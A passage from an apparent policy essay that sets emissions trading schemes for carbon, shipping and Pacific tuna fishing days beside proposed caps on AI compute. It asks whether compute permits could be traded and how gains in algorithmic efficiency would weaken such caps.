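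Emissions from the regulated companies and the matched companies moved together until trading began in 2005. The regulated companies' emissions then fell to 14% below those of the matched companies in the first phase and 16% below in the second. Their output and employment did not fall detectably, and they did not import more carbon-intensive inputs, so the emissions do not seem to have shifted elsewhere. The companies made the cuts mostly by investing in cleaner equipment. The cuts averaged 5.4 million tonnes a year, between 28% and 47% of the total fall in French industrial emissions over the period.

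Even after matching, a typical regulated company emitted about two and a half times as much as the company it was paired with. The matched companies were also all French, and Colmer and colleagues cite research that found cuts in Norway but none in German manufacturing. Still, estimates of the effect from two quite different methods range from roughly 8 to 16%, which is better evidence than anyone has produced for Kyoto.

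Companies cut emissions by 14% in a phase when allowances became worthless, but they still had a reason to cut, because allowances for the next phase, for delivery after 2008, traded at €15 to €20 throughout 2006 and 2007. A new furnace lasts for decades, so a company choosing one cares more about the price in ten years than the price today. Bayer and Aklin similarly argue that, across the whole market, low prices can still change behaviour if companies believe that the cap will last and get tighter. Kyoto gave little reason to believe that, since governments did not agree its second set of targets until the first period was almost over.

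### Article 6.2: trading against targets that countries choose

The Paris Agreement has no common cap, so countries have no allowances to trade. Under Article 6.2 they trade emission cuts instead, which the agreement calls internationally transferred mitigation outcomes. If both countries counted the same cut, they would report more progress than they had made. The rules agreed in Glasgow in 2021 therefore require a corresponding adjustment, in which the seller raises its reported emissions by the tonnes it sold and the buyer lowers its own by the same amount.

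Suppose the seller has a target of 100 million tonnes and the buyer a target of 50 million. The seller cuts its emissions to 96 million and sells 4 million tonnes to the buyer, which emits 54 million.

| Million tonnes | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Actual emissions | 96 | 54 | 150 |
| Adjustment | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Emissions compared with the target | 100 | 50 | 150 |

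Both countries exactly meet their targets, and their actual emissions equal the sum of those targets. Without the seller's adjustment, they would report 146 million tonnes while emitting 150 million.

The arithmetic works for any target, however lax. If the seller had chosen a target of 120 million tonnes, it could have emitted 96 million, sold 24 million and still complied without cutting anything. This is hot air again, as Helm's model predicts, although under Kyoto countries at least had to negotiate their targets.

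Timing makes the accounts harder to follow. Many countries have a target for a single year, such as 2030, but sell cuts made in other years. The rules let such a country average its sales over the whole period. If it sells 10 million tonnes of cuts in 2022 and nothing else in the ten years to 2030, it adds only 1 million tonnes to the emissions it reports for 2030. A buyer with a ten-year budget can use all 10 million.

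Outside experts review whether the reports are complete and consistent, but they cannot reject a weak target or a doubtful emissions cut. At the Baku conference in November 2024, governments settled most of the remaining rules, including how registries connect and when a seller may change an authorisation. They asked one another not to use units with unresolved errors in their records, but nobody can fine a country that uses them anyway, or cancel the units.

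Trade started very slowly. The first transfer for use towards a national target covered 1,916 tonnes, which Switzerland bought from an electric bus programme in Bangkok around the start of 2024. In July 2025 Ghana transferred another 11,733 tonnes to Switzerland, from efficient cookstoves. The two transfers together equal about three hours of Swiss emissions. Guyana has authorised far more, including about 7 million forest credits in 2024, for airlines to use under a separate aviation scheme. Governments had signed roughly a hundred bilateral agreements to trade by late 2025, so more transfers may follow, although such agreements are easy to sign.

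The small volume may reflect sensible caution. A government that sells emission reductions can now no longer count them toward its own target, so it should hesitate to sell if it isn't sure of meeting that target. Host countries under the Clean Development Mechanism didn't face this risk because they had no binding targets.

### Shipping: a standard with a price attached

International shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, mostly outside any country's borders, and Kyoto's national targets left it out. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. It would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, regardless of where they are registered. These ships produce more than 85% of the sector's emissions.

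The framework would limit the greenhouse gas emitted per megajoule of energy a ship uses, counting the production of the fuel as well as its use, but would not cap total emissions. The average is now 93.3 grams per megajoule, according to the IMO. Each year would have an easier "base" target and a stricter "direct compliance" target, and both would tighten over time. A ship that exceeded either target would have to buy remedial units from a central fund. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework*, these would cost $380 a tonne for emissions above the base target and $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets, with prices fixed until 2030.

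Suppose the targets are 90 and 78 grams per megajoule. A ship emits 93 grams per megajoule and uses 400 million megajoules a year, roughly the energy in 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil.

| | Gap, grams per megajoule | Excess, tonnes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the base target | 93 − 90 = 3 | 1,200 | $456,000 |
| Between the two targets | 90 − 78 = 12 | 4,800 | $480,000 |
| Total | 15 | 6,000 | $936,000 |

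The ship emits 37,200 tonnes and pays an average of about $25 per tonne. But if it switches to slightly cleaner fuel, it saves $380 for each of the first 1,200 tonnes it cuts.

A ship that beats the stricter target earns surplus units. A ship of the same size at 68 grams would earn 4,000. The shipowners' association BIMCO (2025) explains that the ship could save its units for up to two years or sell each one once. Other ships could use them only for emissions above the base target. The dirty ship could buy 1,200 surplus units instead of remedial ones, and would pay up to $380 for each. It would still owe the other $480,000 to the fund.

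Since a ship could always buy more remedial units, the market would have a maximum price but no maximum quantity. Growth in trade could also cancel out the benefit of cleaner fuel. If ships' fuel became 20% cleaner while their energy use rose by 25%, emissions would not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

In other respects the design is stronger than Kyoto's. Governments would enforce it on ships registered with them and, as port states, on any foreign ship that docks. A shipowner gains little by registering in a lenient country if the ship still has to call at Rotterdam or Singapore. The IMO can also amend its pollution treaty without waiting for ratifications. An amendment adopted by two-thirds of the parties voting takes effect 16 months later unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, object. Kyoto's Doha amendment needed explicit acceptance and took eight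 years to take effect.

So opponents had to stop the framework before adoption, and so far they have. In April 2025, 63 countries voted for it and 16 against, which gave it 80% of the votes cast (Schuler 2025, *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern*). When governments met in October to adopt it formally, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Lloyd's List, *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*). EU countries voted against the delay, and Russia and China voted for it. An adjournment needs only a simple majority. If countries had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have had 49 votes out of 106, well short of the 71 required.

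American pressure on other governments was part of the reason. The United States opposes any mandatory carbon price on shipping and has proposed voluntary rewards instead. It kept up the pressure the following year. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the plan. Such a threat is the reverse of Nordhaus's idea, in which a club of willing countries would use trade penalties against outsiders.

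Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, found the framework largely intact in September 2026, despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. In November, a working group failed to agree on a text. Researchers at University College London, quoted in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), said most countries that spoke still backed the two targets and the central fund. Several delegations argued that the IMO's air pollution rules could not include compulsory payments.

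The vote planned for 4 December 2026 never took place. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the later work on guidelines and verification harder (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports the remarks). Governments instead approved a three-page outline as the basis for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes:

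- A single target would replace the two at first and split in two later, on a date that nobody has set.
- Shipping companies could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return on the money.
- The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with ships having to comply from 2030.

The investment option looks the most damaging of these, because a company that misses its target could end up owning a profitable fuel plant that it might have built anyway. That raises the additionality problem again. Tonga has objected to parts of the outline. The committee meets again on 8 April 2027, and the adjourned session could resume on 15 October 2027, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*.

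Ships have become more efficient without the framework. IMO data reported by Gao show that international shipping's carbon intensity was 33.1% lower in 2025 than in 2008. Biofuels still made up only 1.2% of the fuel that ships reported using.

The framework may be in trouble partly because of its strength, which is that countries would find it hard to stay out. Ports around the world would apply the rule to every ship, so countries that dislike it have to defeat it. Under Kyoto, a country that objected could stay out while the others went ahead, as the United States did.

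### The Vessel Day Scheme: selling a fixed number of fishing days

Most of the states that run the Vessel Day Scheme are among the smallest in the world. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Together with Tokelau, a territory of New Zealand, they control waters that supply a large share of the world's skipjack, the tuna in most cans. Foreign fleets catch most of it. For decades each state negotiated access on its own, and a fleet that disliked one state's price could buy access from a neighbor instead.

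Since 2007 they have jointly limited the number of days a year that their waters are open to fishing by purse seiners, large ships that surround a school of fish with a net. The limit is about 45,000 days a year. The states divide the days among themselves and sell them to fishing companies. A day of fishing counts as one and a half days for a ship over 80 metres long and half a day for a ship under 50 metres, to allow roughly for the difference in what they can catch.

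States can also trade days with one another, which is useful because the fish move. In an El Niño year, warm water draws skipjack east towards Kiribati, which may run out of days while Papua New Guinea has some to spare. A state that exceeds its allocation gets fewer days later.

Monitoring fishing days is simpler than monitoring a catch limit, since nobody has to weigh fish at sea. Satellite transponders show where each ship is, and purse seiners carry an observer. Disputes are usually over what counts as a fishing day, because a ship can claim it was only passing through or had broken down. A company that breaks the rules risks losing its good standing on a regional register, and with it the right to fish anywhere in the region.

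The states agreed on a minimum price of $5,000 a day for 2012 and raised it to $8,000 by 2015. At that price, 45,000 days bring in at least $360 million. Their income from access fees rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million a year by the end of the decade. High tuna prices helped at first, but revenue kept growing after prices fell sharply from their peak in 2013, so most of the increase probably came from the states selling a scarce right together instead of competing with each other.

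Free-riding is much less of a problem here than in a climate treaty, because a fleet that doesn't pay for days can't fish in the members' waters. Ships could still fish in the pockets of open ocean between those waters, so from 2010 the states licensed ships only if they stayed out of some of the pockets. This condition works against leakage because the members control the fishing grounds that outside fleets want to use.

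The scheme's weakness is that it limits the number of days fished, not the tonnes of fish caught. A company that has paid $8,000 or more for a day will try to catch as much as possible in it. Crews now set out hundreds of floating platforms that attract tuna, each with a satellite buoy and a sonar that shows how many fish have gathered below. They can sail straight to the platform with the most fish instead of spending the day searching.

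Scientists at the Pacific Community, which advises the region's governments, have found that the catch per day has risen since the scheme began. Some of the rise may come from good years for the fish rather than better equipment, and the two causes are hard to separate. Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated in 2019 that better equipment increases the fishing power of the world's boats by about 2% a year. At that rate, 45,000 days would catch 22% more after ten years from the same stock of fish. To offset that, the states would have to cut the number of days to about 36,900.

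The states have left the limit close to 45,000 days. The region's main tuna stocks are in good condition, so the growing catch has not yet done obvious harm. The states also have a financial reason to leave the limit alone. If a ship catches 36 tonnes a day instead of 30 and tuna sells for $1,500 a tonne, each day's catch is worth $9,000 more, and the owner can afford to pay more for the day. Better fishing therefore loosens the cap and raises the price of the days, much as better algorithms would make each permitted unit of compute more productive and more valuable.

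## What limits on compute have been proposed or tried, and could they be traded?

The Pacific states limit fishing days because days are easy to count, and anyone who wants to limit AI compute also has to decide what to count. Governments could limit the size of a single training run, what companies use their chips for, or the number of chips.

Two draft treaties would limit the compute used in any single run. They are Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Christoph would cap the combined compute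 of all high-stakes runs, rather than the compute of each run, and let developers trade permits.

Two proposals would limit how compute is used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies use a smaller share of their compute to make AI more capable. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for inference. Limits on the chips themselves appear in Plan A, the policy recommended in the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, and in the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025.

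| | What it counts | Limit | Who is bound | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | FLOP in one training run | For members to agree | Member states | No |
| Scher and colleagues | FLOP in one training run | 10²⁴ | All countries, if possible | No |
| Christoph | Compute in all high-stakes runs, weighted by risk | No figure | Developers | Yes |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used for inference | Depends on each company's output | Large AI companies | Yes |
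| Dean and Larsen | Share of a company's compute | 20% in their example | AI companies | No |
| Plan A | H100-equivalents and robots | Fourfold growth a year | Member countries and their companies | Yes, among companies |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Performance of chips shipped to a country | About 50,000 H100s over three years | Exporters to most countries | No |

### Limits on a single training run

Miotti and Wasil propose banning the development of AI systems above a compute threshold that governments agree on. They call this a global compute cap, but unlike Kyoto's caps, it sets no total, so a country could carry out any number of runs just below the threshold.

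The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. In a month, about 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach 10²⁴ operations, and ten would reach 10²².

These limits are low. The upper one is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which President Biden's order required companies to report a training run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms may improve. The thresholds could change after the treaty takes effect. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement.

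The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make a training run below the threshold dangerous. Its chip rules are mainly meant to make the training limits enforceable. Members would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities, track new ones from the factory, and control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. People could keep using existing AI models. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead and that everyone would lose some of the benefits of better AI.

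Neither treaty creates allowances that could be traded, because each limits the size of a single training run. If one developer trained a small model and sold its unused operations to another, the buyer could carry out the kind of run that the treaty bans.

A limit on training runs also doesn't restrict inference. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a large language model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and that OpenAI handled around 2.5 billion queries a day in 2025. That comes to 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day, twice what the treaty would allow for a whole training run.

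### Permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's permit scheme, a regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. It would decide which runs count as high-stakes using compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability. Developers would need permits for these runs and could buy them from one another.

The number of permits a developer needs would depend on the risk of its run as well as the size. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier for the number of permits. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 100 units of compute, and a permit costs $1 million. The one with good safeguards has a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits and pays $80 million. The other has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150 permits and pays $150 million. The second developer would save money by improving its safeguards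 enough to get the lower multiplier, as long as the improvements cost less than $70 million.

A fixed number of permits would then no longer fix the amount of compute. If the regulator issues 300 permits, developers could use 375 units of compute at a multiplier of 0.8, but only 200 at 1.5. The evaluators would therefore partly decide how tight the cap is. A favourable evaluation would be worth a lot of money, just as a generous baseline was for developers of carbon projects. Christoph compares the multiplier to the risk weights that determine how much capital a bank must hold, which have the same problem.

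Christoph suggests random audits with escalating penalties instead of monitoring every run, and would spend the auction revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. He acknowledges that developers might split a large project into runs that each fall below the high-stakes threshold. He gives no figures for the cap, the multipliers or the price, so nobody can yet say whether the scheme would slow AI development, or by how much.

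### Allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi instead want to cut the pollution from AI and help smaller companies compete. Their allowances would cover inference but not training, because they think a limit on training would be harsh and would damage research. Only companies that use more than a set number of operations would be covered. They could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding their allowances.

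Each company would get its allowances free, according to a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs. The benchmark is the power an operation should take. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

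Suppose a unit of inference is 10²⁴ operations and two companies each perform 1,000 units a year, which is close to Bornstein and Bedi's estimate for OpenAI. The formula is easiest to follow with annual electricity use, so suppose also that the benchmark is 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) per unit and each allowance covers one MWh.

| | Efficient company | Inefficient company |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances received (1,000 × 500 × 1) | 500,000 | 500,000 |
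| Electricity per unit | 400 MWh | 600 MWh |
| Electricity needed | 400,000 MWh | 600,000 MWh |
| Trade | Sells 100,000 | Buys 100,000 |
| Units it could perform without trading | 1,250 | 833 |

The efficient company earns money from its competitor, which is the point of the scheme. But the formula doesn't cap total electricity use. If both companies double their output, their allowances double, and so does the electricity they use. The planned shipping framework has the same weakness. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall every year and to reduce the number of operations, but a lower benchmark only reduces the electricity allowed for each operation.

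They also offer a proof that companies would use fewer operations under their scheme. In their model, a company that performs x operations loses 1/xᵏ from imperfect results and pays ax in running costs, where k measures how quickly more computing improves the results and a is the cost of one operation. It does best at:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If it must also give up an allowance worth b for each operation, the best choice becomes:

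x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 to about 7.1.

The proof treats the company's allocation as fixed, but under the formula it depends on output. Suppose the allocation follows output without delay. A company at the benchmark then gets one new allowance for every one it uses, so the price b cancels out and it goes back to performing 10 operations. The efficient company in the table gets 1.25 allowances for each one it needs. An extra operation therefore earns it 0.25b, and its best choice rises to about 11.5, more than with no scheme. Basing allocations on average output over the last two years, as the EU does, would weaken this effect but not remove it. Dividing a fixed total among the companies would remove it.

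The free allocation is meant to prevent "AI leakage", Bornstein and Bedi's term for companies moving abroad to avoid paying for allowances. European governments gave steelworks free allowances for the same reason.

### A limit on the share spent on research

Dean and Larsen, who also helped write *AI 2040*, propose letting companies keep their chips but changing how they use them. Each company would record its compute use in chip-hours, sort it into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The most important category is capabilities research, which includes experiments on new algorithms, preparing data, training better models and running AI systems that help with any of these.

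In their example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. A company that is slowing down uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% for customers. This would be easier for a company to accept than switching off its chips, because it would still earn money from customers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lists a similar rule among useful first steps, with 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*.

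A limit on the share of compute used for research allows more research compute as companies buy more chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a company with a million H100-equivalents cuts research from 66% of its compute to 20%, it goes from 660,000 chips for research to 200,000. If its stock of chips then grows at the global rate, it will be back to 660,000 for research a year later, but will stay about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay in AI progress could be longer or shorter than a year, since progress also depends on ideas and on how well researchers use a smaller budget.

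The other difficulty is deciding what counts. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes it safer, but admit they can't define this precisely. They also count conversations with customers if the company later trains on them. Companies could still label research as something else, or have it done on someone else's chips.

These shares would be hard to trade as they stand. One percentage point equals 10,000 chips for a company with a million but only 1,000 for a company with 100,000, so total research would rise if the small company sold a point to the large one. Governments would first have to convert each company's share into a fixed number of chip-hours. That would create a cap that didn't rise as companies bought more chips.

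### Plan A's caps on chips and robots

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and they delay it until 2040. Other countries join later. The main limit on AI itself is a ceiling on how capable models may be, which both countries raise in step. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20%.

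The caps on chips and robots address a different problem, that AI and robots could make one country's economy outgrow the other's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, and the United States could overpower China. The members therefore agree to keep AI-run industry in monitored economic zones and to limit how fast they add chips and robots.

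According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, member countries in the scenario let their output of robots and chips grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies want far more than that, so the permit, at around $200,000 per robot, becomes the expensive part of owning one.

*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a scenario in which governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to the public as a citizens' dividend. People need the money because most have lost their jobs to AI by the mid-2030s. If the American government sold 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of 350 million people. *Plan A by AI 2040* mentions a similar dividend of $45,000 in 2032, although chip permits should raise more than robot permits.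 Astral Codex Ten gives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 because the plan ties it to the amount of compute.

A limit of fourfold growth a year is very loose by today's standards. The world's computing power would grow about 119-fold in four years at Emberson's rate of 3.3 times a year, and 256-fold at four times a year. The cap has an effect in the scenario only because the scenario assumes robots will build chip factories much faster than people do. If that assumption is wrong, the permits would be hot air and would sell for almost nothing, like the EU's allowances in 2007, and there would be no dividend. Rodriguez and Cox describe a tighter limit of one doubling a year, but that seems to refer to economic output rather than chips.

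Trading Plan A's permits makes sense among companies within each country. Letting countries trade with one another would partly defeat the purpose, since the United States could buy China's permits and pull ahead anyway.

The caps might have to cover ordinary computers as well. Plan A leaves consumer chips, such as those in gaming machines, outside the system at first. But if production of these chips looked likely to roughly double, someone could collect enough of them for a secret AI project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments under Plan A could then require permits for consumer chips too, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody can train AI on them.

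The reviewer on LessWrong largely supports Plan A but expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, partly because countries would argue over what counts as a robot. The reviewer would leave the cap out of the first agreement and add it a year or two later. The reviewer also thinks $200,000 is too low a price given the scenario's other assumptions. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains at length how governments would see all compute use but barely explains how they would decide which uses to permit. That is a serious gap in a plan with permits, since Kyoto's trading rules took four years of talks to settle after the treaty.

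### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has come closest to putting national compute quotas into practice, and did so without a treaty. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could keep buying American AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The rule set quotas for all other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland.

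The rule set the quota in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Each country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100s. Exporters would apply for licences, and the American government would normally refuse them once a country used up its quota.

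There were several ways to get more:

- A government that signed an agreement with the United States on technology security and export controls could double its quota to about 100,000 H100s.
- A company based in a country with a quota could apply for trusted status. It could then import up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, outside the national quota.
- Large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could also apply for trusted status, and could then place up to 7% of their computing power in any one country with a quota.
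- Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s, did not count.

Under these exceptions, a cloud company with 5 million chips could put 350,000 of them in Poland, seven times the Polish quota. The rule therefore served more to ensure that companies the United States trusted would run a country's computing than to limit how much the country could have.

The quotas offended many friendly governments. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group, and the European Commission protested that the rule treated parts of a single market differently. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that countries with quotas would turn to China for their AI systems. That objection applies to any limit imposed by one supplier, because such a limit works only while buyers cannot buy elsewhere.

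Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. No country reached its quota, so the rule provides no evidence about whether quotas work. It does show that a government can convert different kinds of chips into a single unit and set national limits in that unit.

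The rule also lacked most of what makes a treaty with tradable allowances work. The importing countries had not agreed to their limits and did not own their quotas. If Portugal had used only 10,000 of its 50,000-chip quota, it could not have sold the rest to Poland, whereas Kyoto let countries sell spare allowances. The rule set no world total either, so a chip that Poland could not buy might go to Germany or Texas instead.

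Negotiations between governments replaced the quotas almost immediately. The day after the withdrawal, Reuters reported that the United States had preliminarily agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That was ten times the country's basic quota for all three years combined.

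## Does a market designed for carbon suit compute?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a power station in Poland or a ship in the Pacific, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere. Governments can therefore let anyone sell an allowance to anyone else and monitor only the total. Proposals for tradable compute permits copy this design, but the harm from a unit of compute depends much more on who uses it and when.

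### Ten small runs or one large one

Suppose ten companies each have a permit for one unit of compute, and training a dangerous model takes eight units in a single run. None of them can train it. If one company buys the other nine permits, it can train the model, although the total compute allowed has not changed.

A market would encourage developers to buy allowances for larger training runs. In a perfectly competitive market, allowances go to whoever values them most (Tietenberg 2003). Larger runs have reliably produced more capable models, and customers pay more for the best one, so one run using ten units of compute may well be worth more than ten runs using one unit each. Trade would then make the largest runs larger, and those may be the most dangerous.

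Economists have studied a similar problem with local air pollution, where trade can concentrate a pollutant in "hot spots". The American sulphur dioxide market, on which US negotiators modelled their plans for Kyoto, let power stations trade across the whole country. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) compared the health damage in 2002 with an estimate of the damage if each power station had emitted only what its own allowances covered. Trade increased the damage by $2.1 billion, or about 2%, because power stations in the thinly populated West had sold allowances to others in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution.

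Trading also saved money at 761 older coal-burning units, where Chan and colleagues found that compliance cost about $200 million less than it would have under a uniform emissions standard. The two figures cover different sets of power stations, so comparing them doesn't prove that trading did more harm than good overall.

Montgomery (1972) worked out a theoretical remedy in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. Regulators set a pollution limit at each measuring point and issue separate permits for each one. A power station whose smoke reaches three towns needs permits for all three. Such a system can meet every local limit at the lowest cost, but Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) point out that each measuring point needs its own market. Tietenberg writes in *Spatial dimension* that no operating air pollution trading programme follows this model. For compute, it would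 mean separate permits for different sizes of run, and the market for the largest runs might have only two or three traders.

Remy Nash and Revesz (2002), in *The design of marketable permit schemes to control local and regional pollutants*, propose a permit market that stays within local pollution limits while keeping most of the benefits of trading. The sulphur market had some protection of this kind, because state and local limits stayed in force alongside it. The equivalent for compute is a fixed ceiling on each training run, combined with trade in the total:

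| Ten permits of one unit each | Largest possible run | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Trade without a ceiling | 10 units | 10 units |
| Trade with a ceiling of 3 units per run | 3 units | 10 units |

Under the last rule, a company that bought all ten permits could do three runs of three units and one of one unit, but not the eight-unit run that produces the dangerous model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a ceiling but no trading, while Christoph proposes trading without a fixed ceiling on each run.

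A ceiling only works if regulators can define what counts as one run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that unclear accounting rules could create loopholes. For instance, a developer can use one model to produce training data for another. This is called distillation when the second model learns to imitate the first. Developers usually count only the compute that trains the second model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A ceiling would give companies a strong reason to leave as much compute as possible out of the count.

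Some harms depend more on total compute. A model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A company with a million chips could therefore run a great many copies at once, and the number of copies affects how fast AI can replace workers, attack computer networks or speed up AI research. A cap on total compute suits these harms better, although a single country that bought most of the permits could still become dangerous.

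### The same compute does more each year

Burning a litre of diesel will release as much carbon dioxide in 2040 as it does today. A floating-point operation won't change either, but better algorithms and training data let developers do more with it. Researchers measure the combined result as effective compute:

effective compute = compute used × efficiency gain

If new methods reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, efficiency has improved by a factor of 10. A training run of 10²⁴ operations can then do what previously took 10²⁵.

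A widely used estimate from 2024, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. Newer evidence suggests a faster rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Under a constant cap, effective compute would grow as follows:

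| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed halves every | Effective compute after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 12 months | 2 times as much | 8 times |
| 2.8× (2024 estimate) | 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 10× (best guess) | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 50× (high end) | 2.1 months | 50 times | 125,000 times |

Other estimates are just as far apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, while MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16- to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025. As a check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match an older one with less compute. But few companies publish how much compute they use, and a model trained to do well on tests may look more capable than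 it is.

The higher estimates may also overstate the gain under a binding cap, because part of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which small models learn from larger ones. If nobody may train a larger model, small models will have none to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes it cheaper to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached, but does not make a higher level possible.

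Some improvements in algorithms also bring their full benefit only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Much of the progress that researchers had credited to new ideas may therefore have come from bigger runs. If so, a cap that stopped runs from growing would slow that progress. But the experiments used tiny models, so the study had to extrapolate a long way to the size of modern ones. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

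A constant cap would still slow AI down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With a tenfold efficiency gain, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. Freezing the size of runs would reduce this to tenfold, or less if efficiency gains also slowed.

Efficiency helps a carbon market achieve its purpose. When allowances are expensive, a steelmaker looks for ways to emit less carbon per ton of steel, so emissions can fall without a cut in steel production. Expensive compute permits would likewise push developers to get more capability out of each operation, but capability is what governments would be trying to limit. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop cheaper methods. They welcome this because they want AI to use less electricity. Under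 a treaty meant to slow AI, such methods would let developers keep increasing capability without exceeding the cap.

Caps on chips have the same weakness. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

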